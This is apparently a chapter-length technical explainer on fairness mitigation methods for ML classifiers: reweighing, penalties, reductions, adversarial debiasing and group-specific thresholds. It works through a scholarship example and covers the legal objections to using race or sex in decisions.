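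This method gives the developer the most explicit control over what may change, but it is awkward to use. The developer must group ages and other numbers into bands, and the estimates become unreliable when few people share a combination of characteristics. The developer must also randomly edit new cases, so the model could receive different ages for two identical defendants. If the model may not use race or sex, the limit on group differences no longer automatically applies to its predictions, and restoring it makes the optimisation harder to solve.

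### Where pre-processing breaks down

A flexible model can relearn a pattern that the developer tried to remove, because it can combine features that look harmless separately. But Kamiran and Calders found that their corrections had more effect on flexible models that are sensitive to small changes in the data, such as decision trees, than on stable ones. When they made a nearest-neighbour model more stable by averaging over more neighbours, both its accuracy and the gap between groups increased. Developers therefore need to test the finished model on unaltered data from people who were not in the training data. Most mitigation attempts in the FairSelect study of stroke patients failed such a test, although not all of them changed the training data.

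Altering data is also hard to justify to the people affected. In the SAT example, if a man and a woman both scored 450, the repair would change his score to 550 and hers to 400. She could reasonably object that the college had changed her result because of her sex. Feldman and colleagues compare their method to a Texas rule that admitted the top tenth of every high school class to the state university, which also judged people by their rank among their peers. But that rule grouped students by school, and courts are much more suspicious of grouping by race or sex. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the US Supreme Court found that a city had discriminated by race when it discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam to avoid a racial disparity. Feldman and colleagues accept that any repair has to deal with this problem. Reweighing is easier to defend because it leaves every record intact and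 does not require knowing a new applicant's group.

The hardest question is whether the base rates should be equal. In the earlier example of a wrong label, 40 people in group B left college only because they ran out of money. Correcting their labels would give base rates of 0.50 for group A and 0.40 for group B. Reweighing sets both rates to 0.42. This removes the whole gap, although half of it was real, and lowers group A's rate, although its labels were correct. A fund that can identify the 40 people would do better to correct their labels than to reweigh the data.

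If the original labels were right, reweighing removes a real gap between groups. Zemel and colleagues mention success at university as a case where groups may differ, and call for methods that do not force equality. Calmon and colleagues suggest limiting differences only among people who are alike in a relevant respect, such as education, as long as each category still has enough people.

Developers cannot use accuracy to tell whether a correction went too far, because accuracy is measured against the same disputed labels. Feldman and colleagues note that a fall in accuracy may be desirable if the original model was accurate because it reproduced past discrimination.

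## Changing how the model is trained

Reweighing and repair change the data once, before training, so the developer learns how much of the gap remains only afterwards. In-processing methods include the gap in the training objective, so that training balances fairness against accuracy at every step. A penalty adds a measure of unfairness to the prediction error that training minimizes. A constraint limits the gap, and the model is trained to be as accurate as possible within that limit. An adversary is a second model trained to infer each person's group from the first model's predictions, while the first model is trained to make this difficult.

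### A penalty for revealing the group

Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, added a penalty to logistic regression, a standard method that turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. Training minimises

prediction loss + η × R + weight penalty

The prediction loss measures how badly the model fits the labels, and the weight penalty is an ordinary guard against overfitting. R measures how much the predictions reveal about the group, and the developer chooses η, which sets how much R counts:

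R = Σ (people) Σ (y = 0, 1) P(y | x, g) × ln[P(y | g) / P(y)]

P(y | x, g) is the model's probability of outcome y for one person, P(y | g) is the average of that probability over the person's group, and P(y) is the average over everyone. R is zero when the groups have the same average prediction. In the scholarship example, the overall selection rate is 0.426. Selecting someone from group A adds ln(0.50/0.426) = 0.16 to R, and selecting someone from group B adds ln(0.315/0.426) = −0.30. Minimising R therefore pushes predictions down in group A and up in group B.

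Kamishima and colleagues tested this on 16,281 US census records, predicting who had a high income. The gap is the difference in selection rates between men and women.

| Model | Accuracy | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 85.1% | 18.9 |
| The same, without sex as an input | 85.0% | 18.4 |
| Penalty, η = 5 | 84.2% | 14.3 |
| Penalty, η = 15 | 80.1% | 5.0 |
| Penalty, η = 30 | 76.9% | 1.0 |

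Only about 24% of the people in these data had high incomes, so a model that predicted a low income for everyone would be right about 76% of the time. Compared with that baseline, the model in the last row (η = 30) has lost most of its ability to predict income, although the gap has nearly gone.

Developers can't tell in advance what gap a given value of η will produce. AIF360 includes the prejudice remover with a default η of 1, and in this test even a value of 5 removed only a quarter of the gap. The penalty equalises only average probabilities, so selection rates can still differ, as they can with Zemel and colleagues' prototypes. Large values of η create many local minima, where training can get stuck, and on artificial data the results became unstable when η exceeded 200. The Alan Turing Institute's *Prejudice Remover Regulariser* adds that the method mainly suits models like logistic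 regression, which leaves out decision trees and deep neural networks.

### From a constraint to weighted classification

A penalty fixes the price of unfairness and lets the gap come out wherever it does. The reductions method works the other way round: the developer fixes the gap, and the algorithm finds the price. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, start from a constrained problem, which for demographic parity is

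minimise err(Q) subject to |P(Ŷ = 1 | G = g) − P(Ŷ = 1)| ≤ ε for every group g

Q is a randomised classifier: a set of ordinary classifiers, each with a probability attached. To decide a case, the software draws one classifier and applies it. Q's error and selection rates are weighted averages of its members' rates, so the algorithm can reach rates between those of any two classifiers.

Each limit becomes two constraints, one against a group's rate being too high and one against its being too low. The Lagrangian attaches a price λ to each constraint k and adds the charges to the error:

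L(Q, λ) = err(Q) + Σ λ_k × (v_k(Q) − ε)

Here v_k is the amount by which the group's rate is above (or below) the overall rate. Agarwal and colleagues treat this as a game in which a learner chooses Q to make L small, and an opponent chooses the multipliers on the constraints to make L large, with their total capped at C. The opponent gains by raising the multiplier on any constraint that Q breaks, and if Q meets them all, its best reply is to set every multiplier to zero. At equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its choice, and if C is high enough, Q is the most accurate randomised classifier that meets the limits.

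In each round, the opponent sets

λ_k = C × exp(θ_k) / (1 + Σ exp(θ_j))

where θ_k is a step size multiplied by the sum of (v_k − ε) over all earlier rounds. A constraint that the learner keeps breaking becomes expensive quickly. The learner then trains the best single classifier at those prices, and this turns out to be an ordinary training problem. For demographic parity, rejecting a person costs 1 if they have a positive label and 0 otherwise. Selecting them costs 1 if they have a negative label and 0 otherwise, plus a charge that depends on their group:

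charge for group g = λ_g / p_g − Σ λ_a

Here λ_g is the penalty on the group's rate being too high minus the penalty on its being too low, p_g is the group's share of the data, and the sum runs over all groups. The training label is the decision with the lower loss, and the weight is the difference between the two losses.

### Two rounds on the scholarship data

Suppose the model's only inputs are the applicant's group and whether they have a high exam score. The high scorers are again the 426 people the original model selected. The fund wants exact parity, so ε is 0. Let C be 1 and the step size 10, which is large enough to show an effect after one round.

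In round one every θ is 0, so all four Lagrange multipliers are 0.2. The two multipliers for each group cancel, so the learner trains as usual. It selects the high scorers and misclassifies 198 of 1,000 applicants. Group A's selection rate is 0.074 above the overall rate and group B's is 0.111 below it.

In round two, the largest penalty weight, 0.44, is for group B's rate being too low. The net weights are λ_A = 0.233 and λ_B = −0.390, so the penalty is 0.55 for selecting someone from group A and −0.82, in effect a reward, for selecting someone from group B.

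| Applicant | Cost of selecting | Cost of rejecting | Training label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, completed | 0.55 | 1 | Select | 0.45 |
| Group A, did not complete | 1.55 | 0 | Reject | 1.55 |
| Group B, completed | −0.82 | 1 | Select | 1.82 |
| Group B, did not complete | 0.18 | 0 | Reject | 0.18 |

No labels change here, but a subsidy larger than 1 would change the label of group B's non-completers to "select". The 274 low scorers in group B include 36 completers, with a total weight of 65, and 238 non-completers, with a total weight of 43. Selecting all of them now misclassifies less weight than rejecting them all, so the new classifier selects the high scorers from group A and everyone from group B. This overshoots badly, and in round three the subsidy favours group A.

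The algorithm keeps the classifiers from all the rounds and stops when their average is close enough to equilibrium. With smaller steps, the average approaches a mixture that uses round one's classifier with a probability of 73% and round two's with a probability of 27%. Group B's selection rate is then 0.315 + 0.27 × 0.685 = 0.50, the same as group A's, and the error rate is about 0.25. Without randomisation, the only rules on these two inputs that give equal selection rates are to select everyone, with an error rate of 0.58, or to select no one, with an error rate of 0.42. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) has a similar small example, in which randomising lowers the error from 1/2 to 3/8.

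Despite its complexity, the algorithm does no better here than reversing group B's rejections at random. Either way, each low scorer in the group has a 27% chance of a scholarship. With only one exam result per applicant, no method could tell the stronger low scorers from the weaker ones. If it had fuller records, the same algorithm could favour the applicants most likely to finish.

### What the toolkit version needs

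Fairlearn calls its implementation ExponentiatedGradient, after the rule it uses to update the penalties for violating the fairness constraints. According to Fairlearn's *Reductions*, it works with any learning algorithm that has the usual functions for training and predicting and accepts a weight for each example. It does not yet support labels with more than two classes. The method covers demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, but not predictive parity or calibration, because those two compare people who received the same decision, and that group changes whenever the classifier does.

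The main setting, difference_bound, is easy to misread. It limits each group's distance from the overall rate, so the gap between two groups can be up to twice the bound. With the scholarship fund's group sizes, a bound of 0.05 would allow a gap of 0.083.

Fairlearn also advertises that the finished model does not need the sensitive attribute when it makes decisions. This helps an organisation that can't ask applicants their race, but it may leave the model with little information for meeting the fairness constraint. If the scholarship model used only the exam score, the most accurate way to reach exact parity would be to reject everybody. In practice, the model meets the constraint by using other inputs that act as proxies for the group.

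Training can also be slow because each round trains a new model. In the worst case, halving the permitted distance from equilibrium quadruples the number of rounds.

Grid search is a simpler variant that returns one ordinary classifier. With two groups, the charges must balance, so in the scholarship example group B's charge is always −1.5 times group A's. The developer tries a range of values for group A's charge, trains a model with each and picks the preferred compromise. This fails on the scholarship data because no value produces a result between two extremes. Below a charge of 0.49, the classifier selects only high scorers, provided that any subsidy for group A stays small, and just above 0.49 it selects all of group B.

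Agarwal and colleagues got better results with richer data. Grid search sometimes did not reach the smallest gaps on the training data, but it nearly matched the randomised method on new data. Grid search becomes impractical as the number of groups grows. With four groups, it must search three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds, so trying ten values in each dimension would mean training 1,000 models for demographic parity or a million for equalized odds.

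### Training against an adversary

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, train a predictor together with an adversary that tries to infer a person's group. For demographic parity, the adversary sees only the prediction. For equalized odds, it also sees the true label, so the prediction helps it only if it carries information about the group that the label does not. For equal opportunity, the adversary trains only on people with positive labels.

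Both models learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes a model's weights in the direction that reduces its loss. Let g_P be the gradient of the predictor's loss and g_A the gradient of the adversary's loss, both with respect to the predictor's weights. The predictor moves against

g_P − proj(g_P onto g_A) − α × g_A

The first term improves the predictions. The middle term removes any part of that improvement that would also change the adversary's loss, since otherwise the predictor could help the adversary. The last term makes the adversary's task harder by an amount that depends on α.

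Suppose the predictor has two weights, g_P is (3, 4) and g_A is (1, 0). Ordinary training would lower both weights, but lowering the first would help the adversary. The projection of g_P onto g_A is (3, 0), and subtracting it from g_P leaves (0, 4). Subtracting αg_A, with α = 0.5, then gives (−0.5, 4), so training lowers the second weight and slightly raises the first.

Zhang and colleagues applied this to the census income data, aiming for equalized odds between men and women. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%.

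| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

The remaining differences were not statistically significant, so the method met its own criterion. But the model correctly identified only two more high-earning women than before (327 instead of 325), and 222 fewer high-earning men. The gap in false negatives closed almost entirely because the model got worse for men. A lender using such predictions to approve loans would treat good male and female borrowers equally, but mainly by rejecting more of the men.

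Zhang and colleagues describe the method as "hard to get right and often touchy", because poor settings make it diverge quickly. Their models got stuck in local minima and often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds, until they increased α and shrank the predictor's steps as training went on. They also prove that a predictor meets the fairness criterion if it converges and completely fools a strong enough adversary, but they acknowledge that the convergence proof relies on assumptions that most neural networks violate.

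### Newer libraries for neural networks

Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 both offer adversarial training, but their versions take over the whole training process. *fairret* (Buyl, Defrance and De Bie, 2023) presents a library of penalties that developers can add to their own training code in PyTorch, a widely used framework for neural networks. One kind of penalty measures how far each group's rate is from the overall rate. Another measures how far the model's scores are from the closest set that would satisfy the fairness criterion. Developers can use several sensitive attributes at once, including continuous ones such as age, but the penalties treat each attribute separately and can miss bias against groups defined by a combination of attributes, such as Black women.

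In tests on four datasets, both kinds of penalty reduced violations of demographic parity and equal opportunity with little loss in the model's ability to rank people, and the distance-based kind did better. Predictive parity was much harder to improve, and the distance-based penalty usually made both fairness and ranking worse, partly through overfitting. The reductions method excludes predictive parity for a related reason, which is that precision divides by the number of people selected, and that number changes as the model learns.

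Neural networks usually train on small batches of data, and Buyl and colleagues warn that these give poor estimates of the groups' rates. A batch of 100 scholarship applicants would contain about 12 completers from group B, so a single decision would move the group's measured TPR by about eight percentage points.

Research has moved faster than the toolkits. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (2025) trains models under exact equality constraints and tests them on the COMPAS data. *MIFair* extends the prejudice remover's approach to combined groups and to more than two classes. But none of the in-processing methods that *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* found in its 13 libraries is more recent than 2020. A developer who wants a newer method will probably have to work from the researchers' own code.

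### Access to training and results on new data

All these methods require control over training and a record of the sensitive attribute for the people in the training data, even when the finished model doesn't use that attribute.

A constraint is enforced only on the training data and may not hold on other data. For most kinds of model, the error in the reductions method's guarantee is inversely proportional to the square root of group size, so a group a quarter as large has about twice the error. For equalized odds, the relevant size is the number of people in the group who share a label, and group B has only 120 completers.

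Overfitting can also leave an error-rate constraint with nothing to correct, as it did with the decision tree described earlier. Delaney and colleagues found the same with a random forest, which combines many trees. Its TPR gap was zero in training and 7.5 percentage points on new data. Demographic parity is less vulnerable, because a model that reproduces the training labels perfectly also reproduces the difference in base rates between groups. A developer can reduce the problem by limiting the complexity of the base model and using held-out data to choose among several fairness limits.

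### Decisions by lottery

According to Fairlearn, its ExponentiatedGradient model can give different answers for the same person on repeated calls. In the scholarship example, a low scorer from group B who applied three times, with a new random draw each time, would have a 61% chance of being accepted at least once. The group's selection rate would also vary around its target, typically between about 0.46 and 0.54 for 400 applicants. Fixing the random seed makes the results reproducible, but it doesn't explain why an applicant was rejected.

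If the fund can't distinguish between 274 people and has money for only 74, drawing names treats them more equally than inventing a distinction would. But this lottery is open only to group B. A low scorer from group A has no chance, and the fund would have to justify that difference even if it removed the randomness.

*Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) describes an earlier technique for converting a randomised mixture into fixed decisions. It preserves the mixture's overall results but typically gives similar people very different predictions. An organisation that keeps the randomness can at least make it open to inspection. Fairlearn stores the individual classifiers and their probabilities, so the fund could calculate each applicant's chance, publish the rule and hold a single recorded draw. An organisation unwilling to explain a lottery to the people it rejects should use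 grid search or another method that returns a fixed rule, and accept a larger gap or lower accuracy.

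## Changing the model's decisions after training

Post-processing methods turn a finished model's scores or yes/no predictions into different decisions, usually with a rule that depends on each person's group. These are the methods still available to a college that buys its scores from a vendor. A developer needs predictions, labels and group membership for some past cases to work out the rule. Most methods also use the group of every new applicant when applying the rule, and this causes most of the legal and moral dispute about them.

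### A threshold for each group

The simplest rule gives each group its own cut-off score. Lowering group B's cut-off selects more of its completers and more of its non-completers, so both the TPR and the FPR rise. The group's ROC curve plots the TPR on the vertical axis against the FPR on the horizontal axis for every possible cut-off.

For equal opportunity, if the scores are fine-grained, the fund can pick a true positive rate and find the cut-off in each group that produces it. Equalized odds is harder because the groups must have the same false positive rate as well. Two fixed cut-offs can achieve this only where the groups' ROC curves cross, which may be only at the ends, where the fund selects no one or everyone. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) solves the problem by randomizing some decisions.

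### Where the two groups' options overlap

If the scholarship fund has only the model's yes/no predictions, it can apply four simple rules to each group. Each rule gives one point on the plot.

| Rule | Group A (FPR, TPR) | Group B (FPR, TPR) |
|---|---|---|
| Select no one | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Follow the model | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.15, 0.70 |
| Reverse the model | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.85, 0.30 |
| Select everyone | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

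By choosing between these rules at random, the fund can reach any point in the four-sided region that has them as corners. Hardt and colleagues prove that no rule based only on the prediction and the group can reach a point outside this region. Any point that lies in both groups' regions satisfies equalized odds, and the fund wants the one with the fewest errors.

That point is where the upper edges of the regions cross. Group A's edge runs from "select no one" to "follow the model", and group B's runs from "follow the model" to "select everyone":

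group A: TPR = 4 × FPR

group B: TPR = 0.70 + (0.30/0.85) × (FPR − 0.15)

The lines meet at an FPR of 0.177 and a TPR of 0.710. To bring group A down to this point, the fund keeps a random 0.710/0.80 = 88.7% of the applicants the model selected and refuses the rest. To bring group B up to it, the fund accepts a random 3.2% of the applicants the model refused.

| | Group A before | Group A after | Group B before | Group B after |
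|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| FPR | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.315 | 0.34 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

Overall accuracy falls from 0.802 to 0.775. On average, the fund refuses 34 people from group A whom the model had selected, including 27 completers. It accepts nine more people from group B, including only one completer. The TPR gap closes, almost entirely because group A does worse, which philosophers call levelling down.

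Requiring only equal opportunity would not help group B either if the fund still minimized errors. The solution with the fewest errors is to refuse 12.5% of group A's selected applicants and leave group B's decisions unchanged, for an accuracy of 0.78. Raising group B's TPR to 0.80 instead would mean accepting a third of its refused applicants (91 people, 12 of them completers), for an accuracy of 0.735. A fund that wants the second result has to require it explicitly, for instance by setting a minimum TPR.

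Software finds the equalized-odds solution with a linear program, a standard method for minimising a quantity under constraints. Its four unknowns are the probabilities of selecting an applicant from each combination of group and original prediction. In this example, they are 0.887 and 0 for applicants in group A whom the model selected and refused, and 1 and 0.032 for those in group B. Orange Data Mining's *fairness, equal odds postprocessing* describes AIF360's version, which returns the probabilities of flipping each prediction.

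### Thresholds that use the full score

With detailed scores, the fund would not have to refuse its strongest applicants at random. Hardt and colleagues set two cut-offs for each group, accepting everyone above the upper one, rejecting everyone below the lower one, and choosing at random in between. If the model predicts one group less accurately, so that its ROC curve lies below the others, equalized odds still limits every group to the results possible on that lower curve.

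Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer uses this method. The user guide demonstrates it on a model that predicts which diabetes patients will return to hospital. To equalise true positive rates between women and men, the software flags every woman who scores above 0.110 and 37% of women who score between 0.096 and 0.110. It flags every man who scores above 0.104 and almost none who score below that.

Under the rule for equalized odds across racial groups, the software ignores the scores of some randomly chosen patients and gives each of them a 51.1% chance of being flagged. This applies to 44.5% of Asian patients, 31.1% of Hispanic patients, 10.7% of African American patients and 7.1% of white patients. The software ignores Asian patients' scores most often because the model predicts their readmissions best. Fairlearn's developers warn that some uses cannot tolerate random positive predictions that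 are unrelated to a person's record.

Some of this randomness is avoidable. Early versions of ThresholdOptimizer used only yes/no predictions, but the current default uses probabilities when the model provides them. Fairlearn 0.13.0 also added a tolerance, so the groups no longer have to match exactly. A scholarship fund that accepted a TPR gap of 0.05 could refuse 19 applicants from group A instead of about 38. Fairlearn's tolerance is not available for equalized odds, but socialfoundations' *Achieving equalized odds on real-world ACS data (ACSIncome)* demonstrates software that has a tolerance for it.

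By default, ThresholdOptimizer trains the model and sets the thresholds on the same data, which risks the overfitting described earlier. A developer can avoid this by training the model first and then setting the thresholds on different data.

Hardt and colleagues estimated what these rules cost a lender by applying them to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They assumed that the lender makes money on borrowers with at least an 82% chance of repaying, and set thresholds for four racial groups.

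| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| The most profitable threshold for each group | 100% |
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

The order of the rules is more informative than the exact percentages. The label counted a default on any of a person's accounts. At the usual cut-off score, that default rate was 18%, while the rate on new loans was only about 2%. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader label partly because it makes the difference between equal opportunity and equalized odds easier to see.

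### Changing only the borderline cases

Reject option classification changes only the decisions near the threshold. *Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control* (Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues, 2018) justifies this with a simple model of prejudice. A decision-maker first judges a person's merit, then adds a bias b for members of a favoured group or subtracts it for members of a disadvantaged one. The bias changes the result only for people whose merit is within b of the threshold, so discrimination is most likely among borderline cases.

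The developer chooses a number θ above 0.5, and the method treats scores between 1 − θ and θ as uncertain. Within this band, everyone from the disadvantaged group (B) gets the favourable decision and everyone from the other group (A) gets the unfavourable one. With θ = 0.6, the cut-off is 0.4 for group B and 0.6 for group A. *Post-processing Algorithms* points out that θ also sets the relative weight of the two kinds of error. Wrongly rejecting someone from group B now counts as θ/(1 − θ) = 1.5 times as bad as wrongly accepting them.

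If 20 of group A's selected applicants and 30 of group B's refused applicants fell within the band, group A's selection rate would become 0.467 and group B's 0.39, and the gap would shrink from 0.185 to 0.077. But the method needs finely graded scores. If every applicant scored either 0.8 or 0.2, as assumed earlier, no decisions would change until θ reached 0.8, when the fund would reject everyone in group A and accept everyone in group B.

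AIF360's version searches for a suitable cut-off and band. By default, it keeps the difference in selection rates within 0.05 in either direction. Kamiran and colleagues also describe a version that uses several models and treats a case as uncertain when they disagree. Another version adds situation testing, a legal technique that compares a person's treatment with that of similar people.

The theory fits a manager who favors one group in close calls. It fits the health-care algorithm much less well, because using cost as the label understated the needs of Black patients, whether or not they were near the threshold. The method also treats everyone within the band as a likely victim or beneficiary of bias, without evidence about the individual.

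### Keeping the scores calibrated

Equalized odds post-processing produces decisions, but a judge or doctor may want a score that means the same thing for every group. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, tried to keep scores calibrated while equalising errors. Their method, calibrated equalized odds, equalises only one kind of error or one weighted combination of the two kinds, because the conflict between criteria described earlier rules out full equalized odds in practice.

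Generalised error rates are calculated from the scores themselves. The generalised false negative rate is the average of (1 − score) among people with positive labels, and the generalised false positive rate is the average score among people with negative labels. To calibrate the scholarship scores, the fund first has to change group B's from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.67 and 0.13.

| | Group A | Group B |
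|---|---|---|
| Generalised false negative rate | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Generalised false positive rate | 0.32 | 0.21 |

Suppose the fund wants equal false negative rates. Without a better model for group B, it can only make group A's scores less informative. The method picks a share α of group A at random and gives each of them the group's base rate, 0.50, as a score. These scores are still calibrated, because about half of any random sample from group A will complete a degree. If everyone in the group got this score, its false negative rate would be 0.50, so

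α = (0.494 − 0.32) / (0.50 − 0.32) = 0.966

The fund would therefore discard what it knows about 580 of group A's 600 applicants. This would not help anyone in group B, and would widen the gap in false positive rates from 0.11 to 0.28. The fund could not equalise false positive rates instead, because group A's rate is 0.32 and giving everyone in group B the same score would raise that group's rate only to 0.30.

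A more informative model would give less extreme results, but Pleiss and colleagues found the same problems in real data. On census data, equalising false negative rates between women and men widened the gap in false positive rates. On the COMPAS data, equal false positive rates were impossible. The method worked well only for predicting heart disease, where the two age groups' combined error costs were already nearly equal. Pleiss and colleagues prove that no other calibrated method can achieve equal costs with fewer errors, unless someone finds a better model for the group with the higher cost. They advise choosing between calibration and equal error rates, and suggest that better data on Black defendants would help more than adjusting COMPAS scores.

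### How OxonFair searches

OxonFair uses one fixed threshold per group and does not randomize decisions. For each group, it sorts people by score and keeps running totals of positive and negative labels, starting from the highest score. The totals at any cut-off are the true and false positives, and subtracting them from the group's overall totals gives the false and true negatives. It can then test a combination of thresholds from these counts, without going back to individual records.

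With 1,000 applicants, two groups and 100 possible cut-offs for each group, there are 10,000 combinations. A naive search would read all 1,000 records for each combination, or 10 million reads in total. OxonFair sorts the records once, then does a short calculation for each combination it tests. It searches a coarse grid first and then a finer one around the best results. If no combination meets the constraint, it returns the cut-offs that come closest.

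Fixed thresholds may miss the best way to satisfy equalized odds. With the scholarship model's yes/no predictions, fixed thresholds could satisfy equalized odds only by selecting everyone or no one. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and describe an extension that randomises between thresholds.

When new applicants' groups are unknown, a second classifier guesses them and OxonFair sets a threshold for each guessed group. The validation data must still record people's true groups, because OxonFair measures fairness between those groups. Suppose lowering the threshold for people guessed to be in group B selects 12 more completers, ten of them actually in group B and two in group A. The TPR then rises by 10/120 = 0.083 in group B and by 2/300 = 0.007 in group A, and the search accounts for both changes. Delaney and colleagues got better results by setting a separate threshold for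 a "don't know" group of people whose group the classifier guesses with less than two-thirds confidence.

The software can also blend the groups' thresholds according to the classifier's confidence about group membership. If the thresholds are 0.5 for group A and 0.4 for group B, someone with a 70% chance of belonging to group B faces a threshold of 0.43. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) gives theoretical support for this approach, showing that the most accurate fair rules use thresholds that depend on a weighted sum of group-membership probabilities. With four groups, however, the search took 411 seconds with blending and less than one second with fixed guesses, and Delaney and colleagues found little difference in the results.

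Blending is still useful for neural networks, because OxonFair can merge the predictor and the group classifier into one network of the original size. On the difficult, gender-dependent labels in a set of celebrity photographs, this reduced the TPR gap between men and women from 26.4 percentage points to 3.9, while accuracy fell from 86.7% to 85.8%. The merged network has no input for gender and looks like any other model, but its decisions depend on an estimate of each person's gender.

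### May a decision depend on the group?

Separate thresholds are uncontroversial when the groups have no legal protection. *Group-Adaptive Threshold Optimization* (2025) sets different thresholds for detecting AI-written text according to the text's length and style, which reduced disparities by 27.4% with almost no loss of accuracy. But treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex is called disparate treatment in US law and direct discrimination in EU law. Fairlearn's developers warn that ThresholdOptimizer might count as either. The Alan Turing Institute's *Equalised Odds Post-Processing* also notes that using the protected characteristic in live decisions may be illegal.

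American employers have particular reason to be cautious about group-specific thresholds. In the 1980s, the US Employment Service converted job applicants' aptitude test scores into percentiles within their own racial group, because the raw scores would have led employers to hire far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. Congress banned this practice, known as race-norming, in 1991. The law also forbids employers to use different cut-off scores on employment-related tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, which is very close to what group-specific thresholds do.

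Lawyers disagree about less direct uses of race. *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal* (2020) considers an employer whose promotion algorithm uses race to offset the racial disparity that a race-blind version would produce. Some scholars defend such systems as affirmative action, but US courts require a strong justification for affirmative action. *Race-Aware Algorithms* argues that this defence concedes too much, because many ways of considering race are not discrimination. Developers make many choices when they build a model, so there is no single correct version whose results people were entitled to. Choosing a better label or filling gaps in the data therefore takes nothing away from white applicants. The article considers using race in predictions about new people a legal grey area, in which some methods may be defensible.

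This argument is weaker for post-processing than for other kinds of mitigation. The scholarship fund already has a finished model, so its records would show which 34 people from group A the model had selected but the fund rejected because of the adjustment. They would be in a similar position to the firefighters in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, whose city discarded exam results it already had.

Corbett-Davies and Goel raise the main moral objection, that equally promising applicants should get the same decision. One reply is that hiding the attribute at decision time does not avoid the problem. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, studied models that use the attribute in training but not afterwards. Such a model still treats the groups differently, through proxies. Suppose a company trains a model to select more women, and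 the model does this by giving higher scores for courses that mostly women take. A man who took those courses benefits, while a woman who studied engineering may lose out. They also found that these models generally lose more accuracy than necessary to reach equal selection rates. Their results make a good case against treating hidden adjustments as morally better than open ones, although a court may still distinguish between the two.

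Another reply is that a single threshold treats people alike only if a score means the same thing in each group. With the health-care algorithm, a lower threshold for Black patients would have treated equally sick patients more alike. But the same reasoning can work against a disadvantaged group. The scholarship model overestimates group B's chances, which would justify a higher threshold for that group.

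Group metrics also cannot show whether an adjustment removes bias or adds it. Hardt and colleagues construct two cases in which the scores, labels and groups have identical statistics. In one, a lender's score relies on race or a stand-in for it, such as the language a family speaks at home. In the other, it relies on income, which affects repayment directly and differs by race. The same correction looks like removing racial profiling in the first case and like affirmative action in the second. Telling the cases apart requires knowing how the inputs affect the outcome.

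Hardt and colleagues defend the adjustment even when it amounts to affirmative action. They make Srebro's point about who bears the burden of uncertainty, and add that the adjustment shifts this burden from people who cannot improve the model to the lender, which can collect better data. This argument is persuasive for a lender that can absorb the loss, but less so for the scholarship fund, where the 27 refused completers from group A would bear much of the burden and cannot improve the model either. Hardt and colleagues recommend post-processing only when better inputs and more data are no longer an option.

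## How well the mitigation methods work when compared

A paper that introduces a mitigation method rarely tests it widely. By one count, 90% of fairness papers use three datasets or fewer. Larger comparisons put many methods through the same tests and measure the accuracy-fairness trade-off, or how much accuracy is lost when a method narrows the gap between groups. The results depend heavily on the data, the type of model and the fairness metric.

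### Early comparisons found no overall winner

Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues (2018), in *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning*, ran four fairness methods and several ordinary models on five datasets. They split each dataset at random ten times, using two-thirds for training and one-third for testing. The same method could look much fairer on one split than on another, so a result from a single split may be due to chance. The smallest dataset, on the firefighters in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, has 118 people, which leaves only about 39 for testing.

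How the researchers prepared the data also affected the results. With one type of model, the disparate impact remover gave more accurate predictions when they coded race as two categories instead of several. No method was both fairer and more accurate than the others on every dataset.

In *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested 12 algorithms, ten of them from AI Fairness 360. Some had several settings, which made 17 methods in all. The team applied them to seven types of model and eight tasks, each a dataset paired with one sensitive attribute, and repeated every combination 50 times.

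| Result of mitigation | Share of combinations |
|---|---|
| Accuracy fell significantly | 66% |
| Gap in selection rates shrank significantly | 59% |
| Gap in true positive rates shrank significantly | 52% |
| Average odds gap shrank significantly | 50% |
| Gap in overall error rates shrank significantly | 24% |

The study's main finding, that mitigation improved fairness in 46% of cases, is the average of the last four rows. This figure is a little harsh because it includes overall error rates, which few of the methods try to equalise. Without the row for overall error rates, the average is 54%, so mitigation still often failed to improve fairness.

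Chen and colleagues also examined whether the gains in fairness justified the loss of accuracy, using a baseline called Fairea. It makes a model "fairer" by replacing randomly chosen predictions with the most common label. In the scholarship example, most applicants did not complete a degree, so Fairea would replace predictions with rejections. Replacing 20% of them would shrink the gap in selection rates from 0.185 to 0.148 and reduce accuracy from 0.802 to 0.758. A method that narrows the gap makes a good trade-off if it beats this baseline.

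Fairea's baseline is easy to beat. It can close the gap only by rejecting everyone, with an accuracy of 0.58, while the earlier lottery among group B's rejected applicants closes it with an accuracy of about 0.75. Even so, a quarter of all results were worse than the original model on both performance and fairness.

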